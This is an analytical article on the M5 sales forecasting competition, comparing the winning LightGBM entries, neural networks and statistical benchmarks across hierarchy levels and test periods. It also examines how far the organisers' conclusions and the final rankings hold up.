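The winning entry forecast each product in each store by taking the plain average of six of its 220 models. For a cereal in a Texas store, two models were trained on everything that store sold, two on its foods, and two on the cereal's department within that store. The wider groups offer more data, and the narrower ones contain products that are more alike. Averaging meant that the winner did not have to decide which mattered more. None of the 220 models combined data from different stores.

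The features covered identifiers, calendar, events, promotions, prices and past sales. The winner chose the final design by testing candidates on the last four 28-day periods of the available data and comparing both their average error and how much it varied.

| Rank | Entrant | Models | Loss | Score | Improvement on ES_bu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | YeonJun In | 220 LightGBM models, six per series | Tweedie | 0.520 | 22.4% |
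| 2 | Matthias Anderer | LightGBM by store, rescaled to follow a neural network | Custom, asymmetric | 0.528 | 21.3% |
| 3 | Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong | 43 neural networks | Modified Tweedie | 0.536 | 20.2% |
| 4 | Masanori Miyahara | 40 LightGBM models, by store and week | Tweedie | 0.536 | 20.1% |
| 5 | Alan Lahoud | 7 LightGBM models, by department, rescaled | Poisson | 0.536 | 20.1% |

Matthias Anderer's entry combined two kinds of model. A separate LightGBM model for each store used calendar and price features but no past sales. N-BEATS, a neural network designed for time series, forecast the five highest hierarchy levels from past sales alone. Tree models such as LightGBM handle trends poorly, and Anderer compensated by multiplying the LightGBM forecasts by constants so that their totals followed the N-BEATS trend. The entry averaged five versions of these forecasts, each made with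 a different multiplier.

Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong used LSTMs, neural networks that carry information forward from one day to the next. They trained 12 networks, saved copies at different points in training, and selected 43 of the copies by testing them on the last fourteen 28-day periods, far more periods than the other leaders used. They also trained the networks on sampled predictions in place of actual past sales, which resembles recursive forecasting.

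Masanori Miyahara used direct forecasting with a separate model for each of the four weeks in each store, so the first week's models could use more recent sales than the fourth week's. Alan Lahoud trained one recursive model per department, then rescaled the forecasts so that each department's average sales in each store matched those of the previous 28 days. In effect, Lahoud assumed that sales at that level would stay flat.

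### How large the margins were

All the top 50 entries beat ES_bu by more than 14%. The 50th-place entry scored 0.576, 0.056 behind the winner but 0.095 ahead of ES_bu. The leading group's advantage over the benchmark is therefore much clearer than the order within the group. Third, fourth and fifth place are tied to three decimals. One forecaster whom Alroomi and colleagues interviewed attributed the final order partly to luck, since a different random starting point might have produced a different winner.

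The contest format increases the role of luck. Coming 20th earns no more than coming 50th, so an entrant can gain from submitting a volatile forecast that might reach the top ten. Kolassa, who credits the point to Ma and Fildes, calls this overfitting to the leaderboard and thinks it is probably unconscious. But he does not believe it could explain why boosted trees did well so consistently.

Makridakis and colleagues point out that the winners of the M3 and M4 beat their benchmarks by less than 10%. The comparison with the M5 is loose because those contests used different data, benchmarks and error measures.

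Outside the leading group the results were much weaker. Only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5%, beat ES_bu.

| Standard | Teams that met it | Share of all teams |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the naive forecast | 2,666 | 48.4% |
| Beat the seasonal naive forecast | 1,972 | 35.8% |
| Beat ES_bu | 415 | 7.5% |
| Beat ES_bu by more than 5% | 249 | 4.5% |
| Beat ES_bu by more than 10% | 106 | 1.9% |
| Beat ES_bu by more than 15% | 42 | 0.8% |
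| Beat ES_bu by more than 20% | 5 | 0.1% |

More than half of the teams would have been more accurate if they had used the last day's sales as their forecast for each of the 28 days. Kolassa thinks the organisers paid too little attention to such figures. He suggests, with deliberate provocation, that the 7.5% of teams that beat exponential smoothing gives a rough prior probability that a company will beat it by hiring data scientists.

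The 7.5% figure is too low as an estimate of a serious team's chance of beating ES_bu. Many teams hardly tried, and only 2,568 submitted anything in June, the final month. Even if all 415 teams that beat ES_bu were among those 2,568, their share would be only 16%. Teams also had to choose which of their submissions to enter. If every team had picked the one that turned out best, 672 of them (12.2%) would have beaten ES_bu. By any of these counts, most entrants failed to beat it. Kolassa's more modest conclusion still holds: beating ES_bu takes more than assembling a standard machine-learning system, and a company should run the simple method first for comparison.

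Kolassa also compared the leaders with ES_bu on individual series and found that the winner had the lower squared error on 58.5% of them. ES_bu beat all five leading entries on 19.3%. Anderer's second-placed entry beat ES_bu on only 6.7%, which Kolassa attributes to the submission containing only whole numbers. For a product that sells 0.3 units a day, the nearest whole-number forecasts are 0 and 1, and both are poor. Such errors can cancel out in the totals, however.

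The 58.5% and the 22.4% are compatible because the first is the share of series on which the winner's method did better, and the second is its improvement in the M5 score. The share of series ignores the size of each win, and nearly all the series are individual products, whose daily sales are so irregular that no method can win by much. The M5 score depends mostly on larger groups. A retailer choosing a method for one slow-selling product would have only slightly better than even odds of gaining from the winner's method.

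### What the organisers concluded, and on what evidence

Makridakis and colleagues drew general lessons from the results. They concluded that machine learning was superior to statistical methods, and that accuracy improved with combined forecasts, cross-learning, careful validation, and explanatory variables such as prices and events. They also saw a benefit in external adjustments, meaning multipliers like Anderer's and Lahoud's. To try to guard against hindsight, they had sent ten predictions to a journal editor five days before the contest began, and they report that most of those about accuracy came true.

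Much of the evidence for these lessons is what the winners did. That is a weak basis for saying why they won, because the other teams may have used the same methods just as often. The organisers obtained descriptions of only 17 of the top 50 methods and had almost no information on the 5,457 teams outside the top 50. They nevertheless write that all of the top 50 used machine learning and, "essentially", cross-learning. This is likely, given what was popular on Kaggle, but it is an inference for the 33 entries without descriptions.

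The top 50 results are also not independent of one another. Entrants published about 650 scripts on Kaggle during the contest, many built around LightGBM, and other entrants could copy them. The teams in 22nd and 23rd place had identical scores at all 12 hierarchy levels.

The 24 benchmarks provide better evidence on some points because a few of them form pairs that differ mainly in one respect. The next table shows a combination's score beside that of the better of its two components.

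| What changes | Score without | Score with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events and SNAP days added to top-down exponential smoothing | 0.720 | 0.679 | 6% better |
| Events and SNAP days added to top-down ARIMA | 0.796 | 0.691 | 13% better |
| One neural network for all series, instead of one each | 0.977 | 0.961 | 2% better |
| One random forest for all series, instead of one each | 1.010 | 1.065 | 5% worse |
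| Exponential smoothing averaged with ARIMA, bottom-up | 0.671 | 0.723 | 8% worse |
| Exponential smoothing averaged with ARIMA, top-down | 0.720 | 0.745 | 3% worse |
| Bottom-up averaged with top-down exponential smoothing | 0.671 | 0.682 | 2% worse |
| Local averaged with global neural network | 0.961 | 0.953 | 1% better |

The evidence is strongest for explanatory variables. Adding events and SNAP days to an otherwise unchanged model reduced the error in both tests, though almost entirely for totals and large groups. Neither test included prices. Miyahara and other leading entrants found price features important in their models, but a model can rely heavily on a feature and still be almost as accurate without it. And ES_bu, which used no explanatory variables, beat both benchmarks that did.

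The M5 results support combining forecasts less strongly than the organisers suggest. They write that averaging exponential smoothing with ARIMA did better than either method alone, and that averaging bottom-up with top-down forecasts did better than either approach alone. Both statements are false on the M5's own score, since bottom-up exponential smoothing (ES_bu) beat every combination that included it. They are closer to the truth when every series counts equally, because the two combinations that included ES_bu then had the best average ranks of all the benchmarks. Combining does reduce the risk for a forecaster who can't tell in advance which method will be better, since each of the four combinations scored better than the average of its two components' scores.

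The top three entries each averaged several models for each series. Miyahara and Lahoud did not, yet their score matched third place to three decimals. Makridakis and colleagues also averaged five of the submitted entries and got a score of 0.510, 2% better than the winner's. But they could not have chosen those five before the contest, because they picked each one for having done best at one or more hierarchy levels.

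Cross-learning helped one of the machine-learning benchmarks and harmed the other. The comparisons between global and local versions are not quite clean, because the global versions also received two extra features describing how irregular each product's sales were, and trained on only three 14-day stretches from each series. All five leading entries used cross-learning, and it plausibly helps with products that have short histories, but the M5 didn't test any strong entry both with and without pooled data.

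Validation means testing a method on past periods that it has not trained on. The organisers note that the top four all validated on at least the last four 28-day periods. They also point to the 257 teams that had a submission that beat ES_bu but entered a worse one. Some of those teams surely validated badly. Others may have made many submissions and had one do well by luck, which no validation can identify in advance. Lahoud used a less orthodox procedure, testing on 500 randomly chosen days, and still came fifth.

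**External adjustments** lack controlled evidence, because the organisers report no scores for the second and fifth entries without their multipliers. The organisers concede that the value of such adjustments needs more study. Nasios and Vogklis say their own entry needed no adjustments because they used several validation periods, one of them a year earlier.

The M5 shows that the winning entry beat ES_bu on these sales, but not how much its machine-learning method, boosted trees, contributed. Unlike ES_bu, the entry also used price and calendar data, pooled products, averaged six models and was tuned over several months of sales. It was the best of more than 5,500 entries, while the organisers ran ES_bu once with automatic settings. None of the top five entries was a statistical method with the same data and the same amount of tuning, so the contest lacks the comparison needed to isolate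 the trees' contribution. Makridakis and colleagues attribute a notable part of the winner's lead over Croston's method to seasonal patterns and explanatory variables, and the rest "probably" to cross-learning and the trees' ability to model non-linear relationships.

### Why boosted trees did so well

The success of trees surprised some specialists. Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, had regarded neural networks as the best models for this kind of data. In *Forecasting with trees* (2021), they attribute the result largely to how easy trees are to use. Entrants could treat LightGBM as a black box. None of the top teams reported changing its code; they spent their time on features, settings, validation and averaging.

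Several properties of LightGBM helped. It includes the Tweedie loss, which the neural-network packages for forecasting lacked, so Jeon and Seong had to write their own version. Multiplying a feature by 1,000 doesn't affect LightGBM's trees, because their yes-or-no tests still separate the same rows. Neural networks are sensitive to scale, which is a problem when one product sells 100 units a day and another sells one a month. LightGBM also accepts missing values, trains quickly, and has default settings that work well on many problems. One entrant came 59th in the accuracy track with LightGBM and very little work on features.

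Januschowski and colleagues ran two neural networks on the M5 product-store series to show how much more care such networks need. They scored the networks' quantile forecasts, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Average quantile loss |
|---|---|
| Winner of the uncertainty track | 0.336 |
| DeepAR, default settings | 0.440 |
| DeepAR, one setting changed | 0.347 |
| MQCNN, default settings | 0.351 |

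Amazon's DeepAR assumes by default that sales follow a bell-shaped distribution called Student's t. Switching to the negative binomial, a distribution for counts, cut its loss by 21% and brought it within about 3% of the winner. An entrant who tried only the default would have greatly underestimated DeepAR's accuracy.

This account weakens the case that trees are inherently better forecasters. A four-month contest rewards methods that give a good result on the first day and then improve steadily. A large company with a permanent research team works under different conditions. Amazon had already replaced random forests with neural networks for its hardest retail forecasts, though only after what Januschowski and colleagues call intense research. For a retailer with a small team, ease of use is a good reason to prefer LightGBM.

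LightGBM's popularity also helps explain its success. Tree-based methods had done well in earlier Kaggle contests, so many entrants probably arrived with working LightGBM code. If most serious teams used it, it would take most of the top places even if another method were equally good. Its success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 5,507 teams used it.

Simpler models may be nearly as accurate. In a thesis on the M5 data, Bagdonas (2025) compared LightGBM and others with DLinear and FITS, two lightweight models that are essentially linear. DLinear and FITS produced forecasts comparable to those of methods that need far more computing, and beat the most prominent of the M5's traditional benchmarks by wide margins.

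Alroomi and colleagues asked 73 forecasting experts why machine learning had won for the first time, and 17 replied. The dataset was the most common explanation, appearing in 60% of the answers. Most respondents still expected machine learning to keep winning. The sample is tiny, and the replies are untested opinions about the cause.

The winner's inexperience led to a further disagreement. Makridakis and colleagues stress that a student who knew little about forecasting beat thousands of rivals, and they would not be surprised if forecasting knowledge became less important. Januschowski and colleagues disagree because they expect large gains to come from redesigning the models, which takes expertise. Kolassa adds that a retailer needs someone who can explain a bad forecast and translate a complicated promotion into features. The M5 tested neither skill, since every entrant received a clean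 dataset and a fixed question.

### The uncertainty track

In the second track, entrants forecast nine quantiles for every series. Everyday Low SPLices, an entry by David Lander and Russ Wolfinger that also relied on boosted trees, won with a weighted scaled pinball loss of 0.154. GoodsForecast came second with 0.159.

de Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021), in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*, describe the entry from Lokad, which came sixth with 0.162. They list its margins over the organisers' six benchmarks at each hierarchy level. From these one can work out that ARIMA, the best of the six, scored about 0.205, so the winner's loss was about 25% lower. That is close to the winner's margin over ES_bu in the accuracy track.

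The Lokad entry used no machine learning, yet it had the best score of all for single products in single stores. It adapts exponential smoothing to counts. Each day has a multiplier $l_t$ for its weekday, month, day of the month and any special event, which the team calculated from the sales of the whole department in that store. The model keeps a running estimate $z_t$ of the product's underlying sales:

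$$\lambda_t=z_t\,l_t,\qquad z_{t+1}=\alpha\,\frac{y_t}{l_t}+(1-\alpha)\,z_t$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the expected number of sales and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the underlying level adjusts to new sales. Suppose a product's underlying level is 2 units and Saturdays have a multiplier of 1.5, so the model forecasts 3 sales for a Saturday. If the shop sells 6, the model divides by 1.5 to get 4. With $\alpha=0.1$, the underlying level rises from 2 to 2.2.

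Actual sales vary around $\lambda_t$ according to a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is larger than its mean. To forecast four weeks, the team simulated 10,000 possible futures day by day and took the quantiles from the results. The model left out prices and stock shortages. De Rezende and colleagues believe that it needed far less code and computing than entries with similar scores. It shows that a statistical model could match the best machine learning on the M5's most detailed series, although it is not purely local, since it uses department-level multipliers for individual products.

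Boosted trees could also predict quantiles well without being trained to do so. Januschowski and colleagues converted the forecasts of the accuracy track's winning entry, which predicted only averages, to quantiles. Their method finds all past rows where the model gave nearly the same forecast and takes the quantiles of actual sales in those rows. If the model predicts 0.5 units, for example, the 97.5% quantile is the level that sales stayed at or below in 97.5% of past cases with a forecast near 0.5. The converted forecasts had an average loss of 0.356 at the product-store level, compared with 0.336 for the winner of the uncertainty track and 0.357 for the runner-up. The accuracy winner's models seem to have been good in general at predicting single products, even though the entry's largest gains were on totals.

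Kolassa objected to the organisers' choice of benchmarks in this track. Standard exponential smoothing and ARIMA assume that errors are normally distributed, so for a product that sells a few units a week, they can produce a lower quantile of minus one unit. Such benchmarks might be too easy to beat, so Kolassa reran the comparison with six methods suited to count data.

The two simplest methods use past sales directly. One takes the quantiles of a product's whole sales history, and the other does so separately for each day of the week, so a forecast for Saturday uses only past Saturdays. The other four fit standard count distributions to the history, two of them with an extra allowance for zeros.

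| Method | Total sales (level 1) | Product in a store (level 12) | All 12 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lokad's entry | 0.081 | 0.264 | 0.162 |
| ARIMA (calculated from Lokad's margins) | about 0.16 | about 0.30 | about 0.205 |
| Past sales, by weekday | 0.507 | 0.310 | 0.428 |
| Past sales, all days | 0.501 | 0.312 | 0.443 |
| Negative binomial with extra zeros | 3.034 | 0.312 | 1.236 |
| Poisson with extra zeros | 1.074 | 0.327 | 0.798 |
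| Negative binomial or a related distribution | 3.034 | 0.349 | 1.872 |
| Poisson | 1.074 | 0.360 | 0.813 |

For single products in single stores, Kolassa found these methods competitive with the top 50 entries as a group, though the best of the methods was 17% worse than Lokad's entry. They did badly for larger groups of products or stores, and Kolassa suspects that numerical problems in fitting the distributions caused the worst figures. The methods also give sales from 2011 the same weight as last month's, which is a serious handicap if a store's total sales have changed since then. Kolassa concluded that the results of the uncertainty track hold up against more suitable benchmarks.

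Kolassa was surprised that ARIMA, with its unsuitable normal distribution, beat the six count methods even at level 12, possibly because ARIMA responds to recent changes in sales and they don't. Ziel's results fit this explanation. His model also used count distributions, but their averages and spreads depended on recent sales, the weekday, the product and the store. At level 12, the negative binomial version was about 8% better than ARIMA, and choosing the most suitable distribution for each group of similar products raised the gain to more than 10%. The best M5 entries were about 12% better. Ziel's model came close with simple linear equations and no data on prices, SNAP days or holidays.

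## Whether the ranking holds at other hierarchy levels and in other months

The winner's 22.4% lead over ES_bu is an average over 12 hierarchy levels and 28 days in May and June 2016. A retailer may care about only one of those levels and will have to forecast other months. The organisers' published scores are enough to answer most of the question about levels. For other months, the best evidence comes from experiments that Ma and Fildes ran after the contest.

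### Where the winner's lead came from

Makridakis and colleagues list the scores of the top 50 entries at every level. The last column below gives the best score among those 50, with that team's final place in brackets.

| Level | ES_bu | Winner | Winner's lead | Best of the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Total | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% | 0.162 (28th) |
| 2 State | 0.514 | 0.310 | 40% | 0.294 (2nd) |
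| 3 Store | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% | 0.400 (1st) |
| 4 Category | 0.478 | 0.277 | 42% | 0.246 (2nd) |
| 5 Department | 0.557 | 0.365 | 34% | 0.349 (2nd) |
| 6 Category in a state | 0.577 | 0.390 | 32% | 0.381 (2nd) |
| 7 Department in a state | 0.654 | 0.474 | 28% | 0.474 (1st) |
| 8 Category in a store | 0.643 | 0.480 | 25% | 0.480 (1st) |
| 9 Department in a store | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% | 0.573 (1st) |
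| 10 Product, all stores | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% | 0.950 (3rd) |
| 11 Product in a state | 0.969 | 0.929 | 4% | 0.917 (3rd) |
| 12 Product in a store | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% | 0.875 (6th) |

The gaps between ES_bu and the winner add up to 1.806 over the 12 levels, and levels 1 to 9 account for 1.689 (94%) of that. This is partly because those levels carry 75% of the score's weight and partly because the winner improved on ES_bu by more per level there. If the organisers had scored only levels 10 to 12, the winner's forecasts would have beaten ES_bu by 4%.

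Other benchmarks beat ES_bu at the top and bottom levels of the hierarchy. For total sales, top-down exponential smoothing with events and SNAP days scored 0.350, which cuts the winner's lead to 43%. For single products in single stores, an average of bottom-up and top-down exponential smoothing scored 0.905, which cuts it to 2.3%. No other entry did much better at that level, where chance dominates, and the best one beat ES_bu by 4.4%. The top 50 entries became less accurate at the product levels as the forecasts reached further ahead, but their errors for larger groups stayed roughly the same over the four weeks.

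No team ranked first at every level of the hierarchy. The best forecaster of total sales finished 28th overall, and the overall winner ranked 13th, 12th and 11th among the top 50 at levels 10, 11 and 12. Makridakis and colleagues conclude that different levels call for different methods. But using the best entry at each level would have given an average score of 0.508, only 2.3% better than the winner's. A forecaster would also have had to know in advance which entry to use at each level.

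The order also changes when every series counts equally. When the M5's top 50 methods are reordered by average rank over all series, the original top five come 13th, 47th, 6th, 17th and 29th. In the M4, by contrast, the five most accurate methods also had the five best average ranks. ES_bu has a better average rank than nine of the M5's top 50, including the runner-up.

Matthias Anderer, the runner-up, deliberately accepted worse forecasts at the bottom of the hierarchy to get better ones at the top. The entry led the top 50 at levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 but came 48th, 49th and 48th at the three product levels, and at level 10 its score of 1.023 was worse than ES_bu's. In *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts*, Anderer and Li (2021) explain this choice and argue that it suits head-office managers and investors, who may care more about a state's total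 sales than about one product in one store.

The organisers describe Anderer's multipliers as adjustments to finished forecasts, but in Anderer and Li's account they act during training. If $e$ is actual sales minus the forecast, the slope of the training loss is

$$\text{gradient}=\begin{cases}-2e & \text{if } e<0\\ -2\lambda e & \text{if } e\ge 0\end{cases}$$

A multiplier $\lambda$ above 1 penalizes forecasts that are too low more than those that are too high. Suppose a product sells nothing on half its days and two units on the other half. With $\lambda=1$ the best constant forecast is 1 unit, and with $\lambda=1.2$ it is 1.09. Anderer searched for the $\lambda$ that brought the sum of the product forecasts closest to the N-BEATS forecast of total sales. Kolassa noticed that the submission rounded forecasts to whole numbers, which probably made the product forecasts even worse.

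The ranking also varied by hierarchy level in the uncertainty track, where Lokad's entry was the best for single products in single stores but not overall. In *Number One at the SKU Level in the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Lokad's chief executive, Vermorel, suspects that the two-parameter negative binomial distribution is too rigid for the smoother sales of large groups, though the team never tested this. Vermorel also argues that the boosted trees and neural networks cannot have found any pattern that Lokad's simple model missed, because they would then have beaten it by a wide margin on single products. That doesn't follow, because where chance dominates, a model can find a real pattern and gain only a percent or two from it.

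### Why good product forecasts can add up to a bad total

The error in a bottom-up total is the sum of the product errors. Let $e_i$ be the error on product $i$ of $N$ products. If the forecasts are right on average, the expected squared error of the total is its variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\Big)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{Var}(e_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(e_i,e_j)$$

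The variances on the right measure how well the method forecasts each product, and training with an ordinary loss is meant to reduce them. The covariances measure whether the errors on two products tend to go in the same direction. Ma and Fildes, who apply this formula to the M5, point out that pooled bottom-up models are trained without accounting for the covariances.

A small correlation between products' forecast errors can greatly increase the error of their total, because there are far more pairs of products than products. If 1,000 products have unrelated errors, each with a variance of 1, the variance of the total is 1,000 and its typical error (the square root) is about 32 units. If every pair of errors instead has a correlation of 0.01, the 499,500 pairs add 2 × 499,500 × 0.01 = 9,990 to the variance. It rises to 10,990, and the typical error more than triples to about 105 units.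 Twenty-eight days of sales are too few to detect a correlation of 0.01 between two products, since chance alone often produces correlations of 0.2 in a sample that small.

A model that forecasts every product more accurately can therefore forecast their total less accurately. Suppose a new model cuts the variance of each product's forecast error from 1 to 0.9 but raises the correlation between those errors from 0.01 to 0.012. The variance of the total's error then rises by 6%, to 11,689.

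Errors are correlated across products when something the model does not account for affects many of them at once. For example, a storm keeps customers at home, or sales grow across a whole store and the forecasts adjust slowly. If the shared error lasts for the whole test period, it behaves like a bias, and the square of the summed bias is added to the variance in the formula.

### Later attempts to forecast products and totals together

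*Hierarchical Forecasting at Scale* (Sprangers, Wadman and colleagues, 2023) changes the training loss to account for shared errors. Its LightGBM model still forecasts only individual products in individual stores, but the loss adds up the squared errors at every hierarchy level, dividing each squared error by the size of the group. If the model's total for food in Texas is too low, training nudges up the forecast for every food product in every Texas store, including forecasts that looked accurate on their own.

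On the M5 data, this loss reduced the root mean squared error over all series from 22.39 to 19.54, or 13%, compared with the same model trained on ordinary squared error. The reduction ranged from zero to 20% depending on the hierarchy level. Compared with the Tweedie loss that many M5 entrants used, the reduction was about 5%. Nearly all of the gain came in the third and fourth weeks of the forecast, when errors fell by about a fifth, compared with 1% or 2% in the first two weeks.

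The choice of groups mattered too. When Sprangers and colleagues trained the model with random groups, its error was 5% higher than with no groups. Adding weekly, monthly and yearly totals to the store and product groups made it 33% higher. They trained each model from ten random starting points, which reduces the effect of chance in training, but the results could still depend on the choice of month.

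Zhao and Abolghasemi (2024), in *Local vs. Global Models for Hierarchical Forecasting*, studied the three product levels, treating each of the 3,049 products as a small hierarchy with one total, three states and ten stores. A local LightGBM (average scaled error 1.055) was about as accurate as ARIMA (1.063). Their two global LightGBM versions had errors 12% and 21% lower than the local one. This gives the organisers' claim about cross-learning some of the support it lacked, at least for individual products.

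Pooling has a trap, however. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, trained tree models on individual series and then asked them to forecast the grand total directly, without adding anything up. On monthly M5 sales, the forecast was 496 times too low. Because trees predict averages of past sales, the model can hardly predict more than its best-selling product ever sold. If that maximum is $c$ and the true total is $A$, the forecast falls short by at least

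$$1-\frac{c}{A}$$

If the best-seller sold 200 units and the total was 40,000, the forecast would be at least 99.5% too low. Islam and Mohammed found the same collapse in four other datasets, and it recurred on each starting date where they could repeat the test from several. Dividing each series by its own average size before training prevents the collapse. Adding the totals to the training data worked for a small hierarchy but failed on the M5, where the product series far outnumbered the totals.

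The leading M5 entries did not face this because they forecast product sales and summed the forecasts. Their strong results for total sales therefore reflect the accuracy of those sums, which are exposed to errors shared across products.

### Five test periods instead of one

Ma and Fildes wanted to know whether the success of pooled bottom-up forecasting was robust or an accident of the official test period. They split the last 140 days of the data into five successive 28-day test periods, from 1 February to 19 June 2016. (They give 1 January as the starting date, but five periods of 28 days reach back only to 1 February.) The last two are the M5's own validation and test periods. They ran five methods on each:

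- **Recursive LightGBM:** one recursive model for all 30,490 product-store series.
- **Direct LightGBM:** the same, but without the recent-sales features.
- **Middle-out LightGBM:** one model for the 70 store-departments. It splits each forecast among the products according to their share of the previous four weeks' sales.
- **Bottom-up regression:** a separate linear regression for each product-store series, based on price, weekday, month and events, with no past sales.
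- **Reconciled regression:** a separate regression for each of the 42,840 series at all levels, followed by optimal reconciliation.

The two bottom-up LightGBM models used features from the winning entry. For total sales (level 1), the five methods scored as follows.

| Test period in 2016 | Recursive | Direct | Middle-out | Bottom-up regression | Reconciled regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
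| 1–28 February | 0.400 | 0.561 | 0.298 | 0.780 | 0.686 |
| 29 February – 27 March | 0.558 | 0.550 | 0.410 | 0.471 | 0.444 |
| 28 March – 24 April | 0.589 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.354 | 0.312 |
| 25 April – 22 May (validation) | 0.213 | 0.565 | 0.368 | 0.484 | 0.546 |
| 23 May – 19 June (official test) | 0.537 | 0.188 | 0.277 | 0.404 | 0.446 |
| Average | 0.459 | 0.420 | 0.315 | 0.499 | 0.487 |

In the validation period, the recursive model came first and the direct model last. Four weeks later they had swapped places. Middle-out came first or second every time.

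For single products in single stores, the results barely changed from month to month. The recursive model came first in all five periods, and all three LightGBM models beat both regressions every time. The recursive model's lead over bottom-up regression stayed between 9% and 11%. But that regression was a weaker benchmark at this level than ES_bu. In the official test period, the regression scored 0.953, ES_bu 0.915 and the recursive model 0.867, which is 5% better than ES_bu. Ma and Fildes did not run ES_bu, so the recursive model's lead over it in the other four periods is unknown.

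Ma and Fildes attribute the swings to covariances between the errors on different series. The recursive model's errors had the lowest average correlation of the three LightGBM models in the validation period, but the highest at the most aggregated levels in the official test period. Over all five periods combined, middle-out had the lowest. The explanation follows almost from arithmetic, because the product errors barely changed and only shared errors could have moved the totals so much. It does not show why errors were shared in one month and not in the next. Ma and Fildes suggest local shocks such as extreme weather, which the M5 files do not record.

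They also reran the winner's code on all five periods, and built a blend that takes its forecasts for levels 1 to 9 from the middle-out model and those for single products from the recursive model, then reconciles them. These are the overall M5 scores:

| Method | Feb | Mar | Apr | Validation | Official test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciled blend | 0.532 | 0.621 | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.560 | 0.556 |
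| Middle-out LightGBM | 0.534 | 0.631 | 0.509 | 0.576 | 0.567 | 0.563 |
| Winner's combination | 0.617 | 0.632 | 0.518 | 0.634 | 0.518 | 0.584 |
| Direct LightGBM | 0.680 | 0.683 | 0.515 | 0.652 | 0.510 | 0.608 |
| Recursive LightGBM | 0.597 | 0.669 | 0.658 | 0.477 | 0.660 | 0.612 |
| Bottom-up regression | 0.852 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.661 | 0.669 | 0.696 |
| Reconciled regression | 1.032 | 0.779 | 0.594 | 0.777 | 0.881 | 0.813 |

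The blend beat the middle-out model in every period, though never by much. It was as accurate as middle-out on totals and nearly as accurate as the recursive model on single products.

The rerun also helps explain why the winner averaged six kinds of model. Over the five periods, the six had average errors between 0.577 and 0.735, with a mean of 0.646. The combination's average error was 0.584, 10% lower than that mean. Recursive models trained by store-department did slightly better alone, at 0.577, but nobody in June 2020 could have identified them beforehand, so combining gave a good deal of protection against picking a worse kind.

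External adjustments did less well. N-BEATS, which Anderer used as a guide to total sales, scored 0.585 at level 1 in the validation period and 0.344 in the official test period. The middle-out model and direct LightGBM did better in both periods. Anderer's finished entry still scored 0.186 for total sales, far better than N-BEATS, probably because the multipliers used only the general level of sales from N-BEATS and kept LightGBM's daily pattern. If so, whether such an adjustment helps depends on how far off the product forecasts are that month.

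### How much of a lottery it was

Ma and Fildes conclude that inconsistent performance makes the M5 final rankings "somewhat of a lottery". The results of the two pooled LightGBM models strongly support this. The models used the same software and sales data, and differed mainly in how they handled recent sales. In the official test period, the direct model scored 0.510, which would have won the M5, while the recursive model scored 0.660, less than 2% better than ES_bu. But the recursive model had done far better in the validation period, so a team that had built both and trusted the public leaderboard would have submitted that one.

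The prizewinners' records look similar. Masanori Miyahara's fourth-placed method had scored 0.630, 0.656, 0.509 and 0.613 in the four earlier periods, and Miyahara did not expect a high place. Its five-period average is 0.589, almost the same as the winner's. The winner's combination scored worse than the middle-out model in four of the five periods, even though the winner had tuned the design on 28-day periods that overlap with those four.

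The winner's combination beat bottom-up regression in all five periods, but its lead ranged from 4% in the validation period to 28% in February. It led by 23% in the official test period and by an average of 15% over the other four. The regression's overall score in the official period, 0.669, is almost identical to ES_bu's 0.671, so it is a fair stand-in for ES_bu on the combined score. If so, the headline lead of 22.4% is on the high side, and something nearer 15% is a better guess for an ordinary month. A drop like this is expected, because the entry that comes first among thousands has usually had a lucky month as well as a good method.

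"Lottery" is thus a good description of the order of the strong entries, but not of the gap between them and simple methods. The middle-out model that Ma and Fildes favour beats the winner's combination by an average of 0.020 over the five periods, but the standard error is 0.023, so the advantage could easily be chance. Ma and Fildes also designed the model after the contest, when they could see the test data, and they acknowledge that it depends on choosing the right middle level.

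Hewamalage and colleagues ranked the top 50 on the first 14 days of the official test period and again on the last 14, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| Level | Correlation between the two halves |
|---|---|
| Total sales | 0.24 |
| Department in a store | 0.39 |
| Product in a store | 0.74 |
| All 12 levels combined | −0.14 |

They consider it "very unlikely" that a ranking over 28 days will hold in other periods. As in Ma and Fildes, rankings are stable for products and unstable for totals. The negative correlation for the combined score probably overstates the instability. Forecasting 15 to 28 days ahead is a different task from forecasting 1 to 14 days ahead, as Hewamalage and colleagues note, and some methods suit one better than the other. The top 50 were also selected on their scores over both halves together, so a team with a weak first half needed a strong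 second half to make the list. This pushes the correlation down even if skill persists.

All of this evidence covers February to June 2016, so it excludes the back-to-school season, Thanksgiving and Christmas, when shared shocks to demand are presumably largest and a bottom-up method's totals could be least accurate.

### What a single test period rewards

The reward for volatile forecasts that Kolassa described can be large when there is only one test period. Suppose a steady method scores 0.56 every month (lower is better), while an erratic one scores 0.51 in one month out of five and 0.63 in the others, for an average of 0.606. The fifth-place entry in the M5, the last to earn a general prize, scored 0.536, so the erratic method would have a one-in-five chance of a prize and the steady one would have none. An entrant who wants a prize should therefore submit the erratic method, even though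 the steady one would be better for a retailer.

In the rerun, Ma and Fildes's blend beat direct LightGBM in four periods out of five. In the official test period, however, the blend would have placed about 27th and won nothing, while direct LightGBM would have won the $25,000. For this reason, Kolassa would trust a method more if it did well repeatedly.

The public leaderboard also allowed overfitting to the validation period. At five entries a day, a team could test up to 450 versions of its forecasts on the same 28 days, and a team that chose the version with the best score was selecting partly for luck. By default, the competition entered each team's version with the best validation score, which had the same effect.

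Ma and Fildes recommend that future competitions use several rolling test periods. Entrants would forecast 28 days, see the actual sales, update their models and forecast the next 28. The final ranking would use each method's average result across the periods, so an erratic method's bad months would count against it. Thirteen such periods would cover a whole year, including Christmas.

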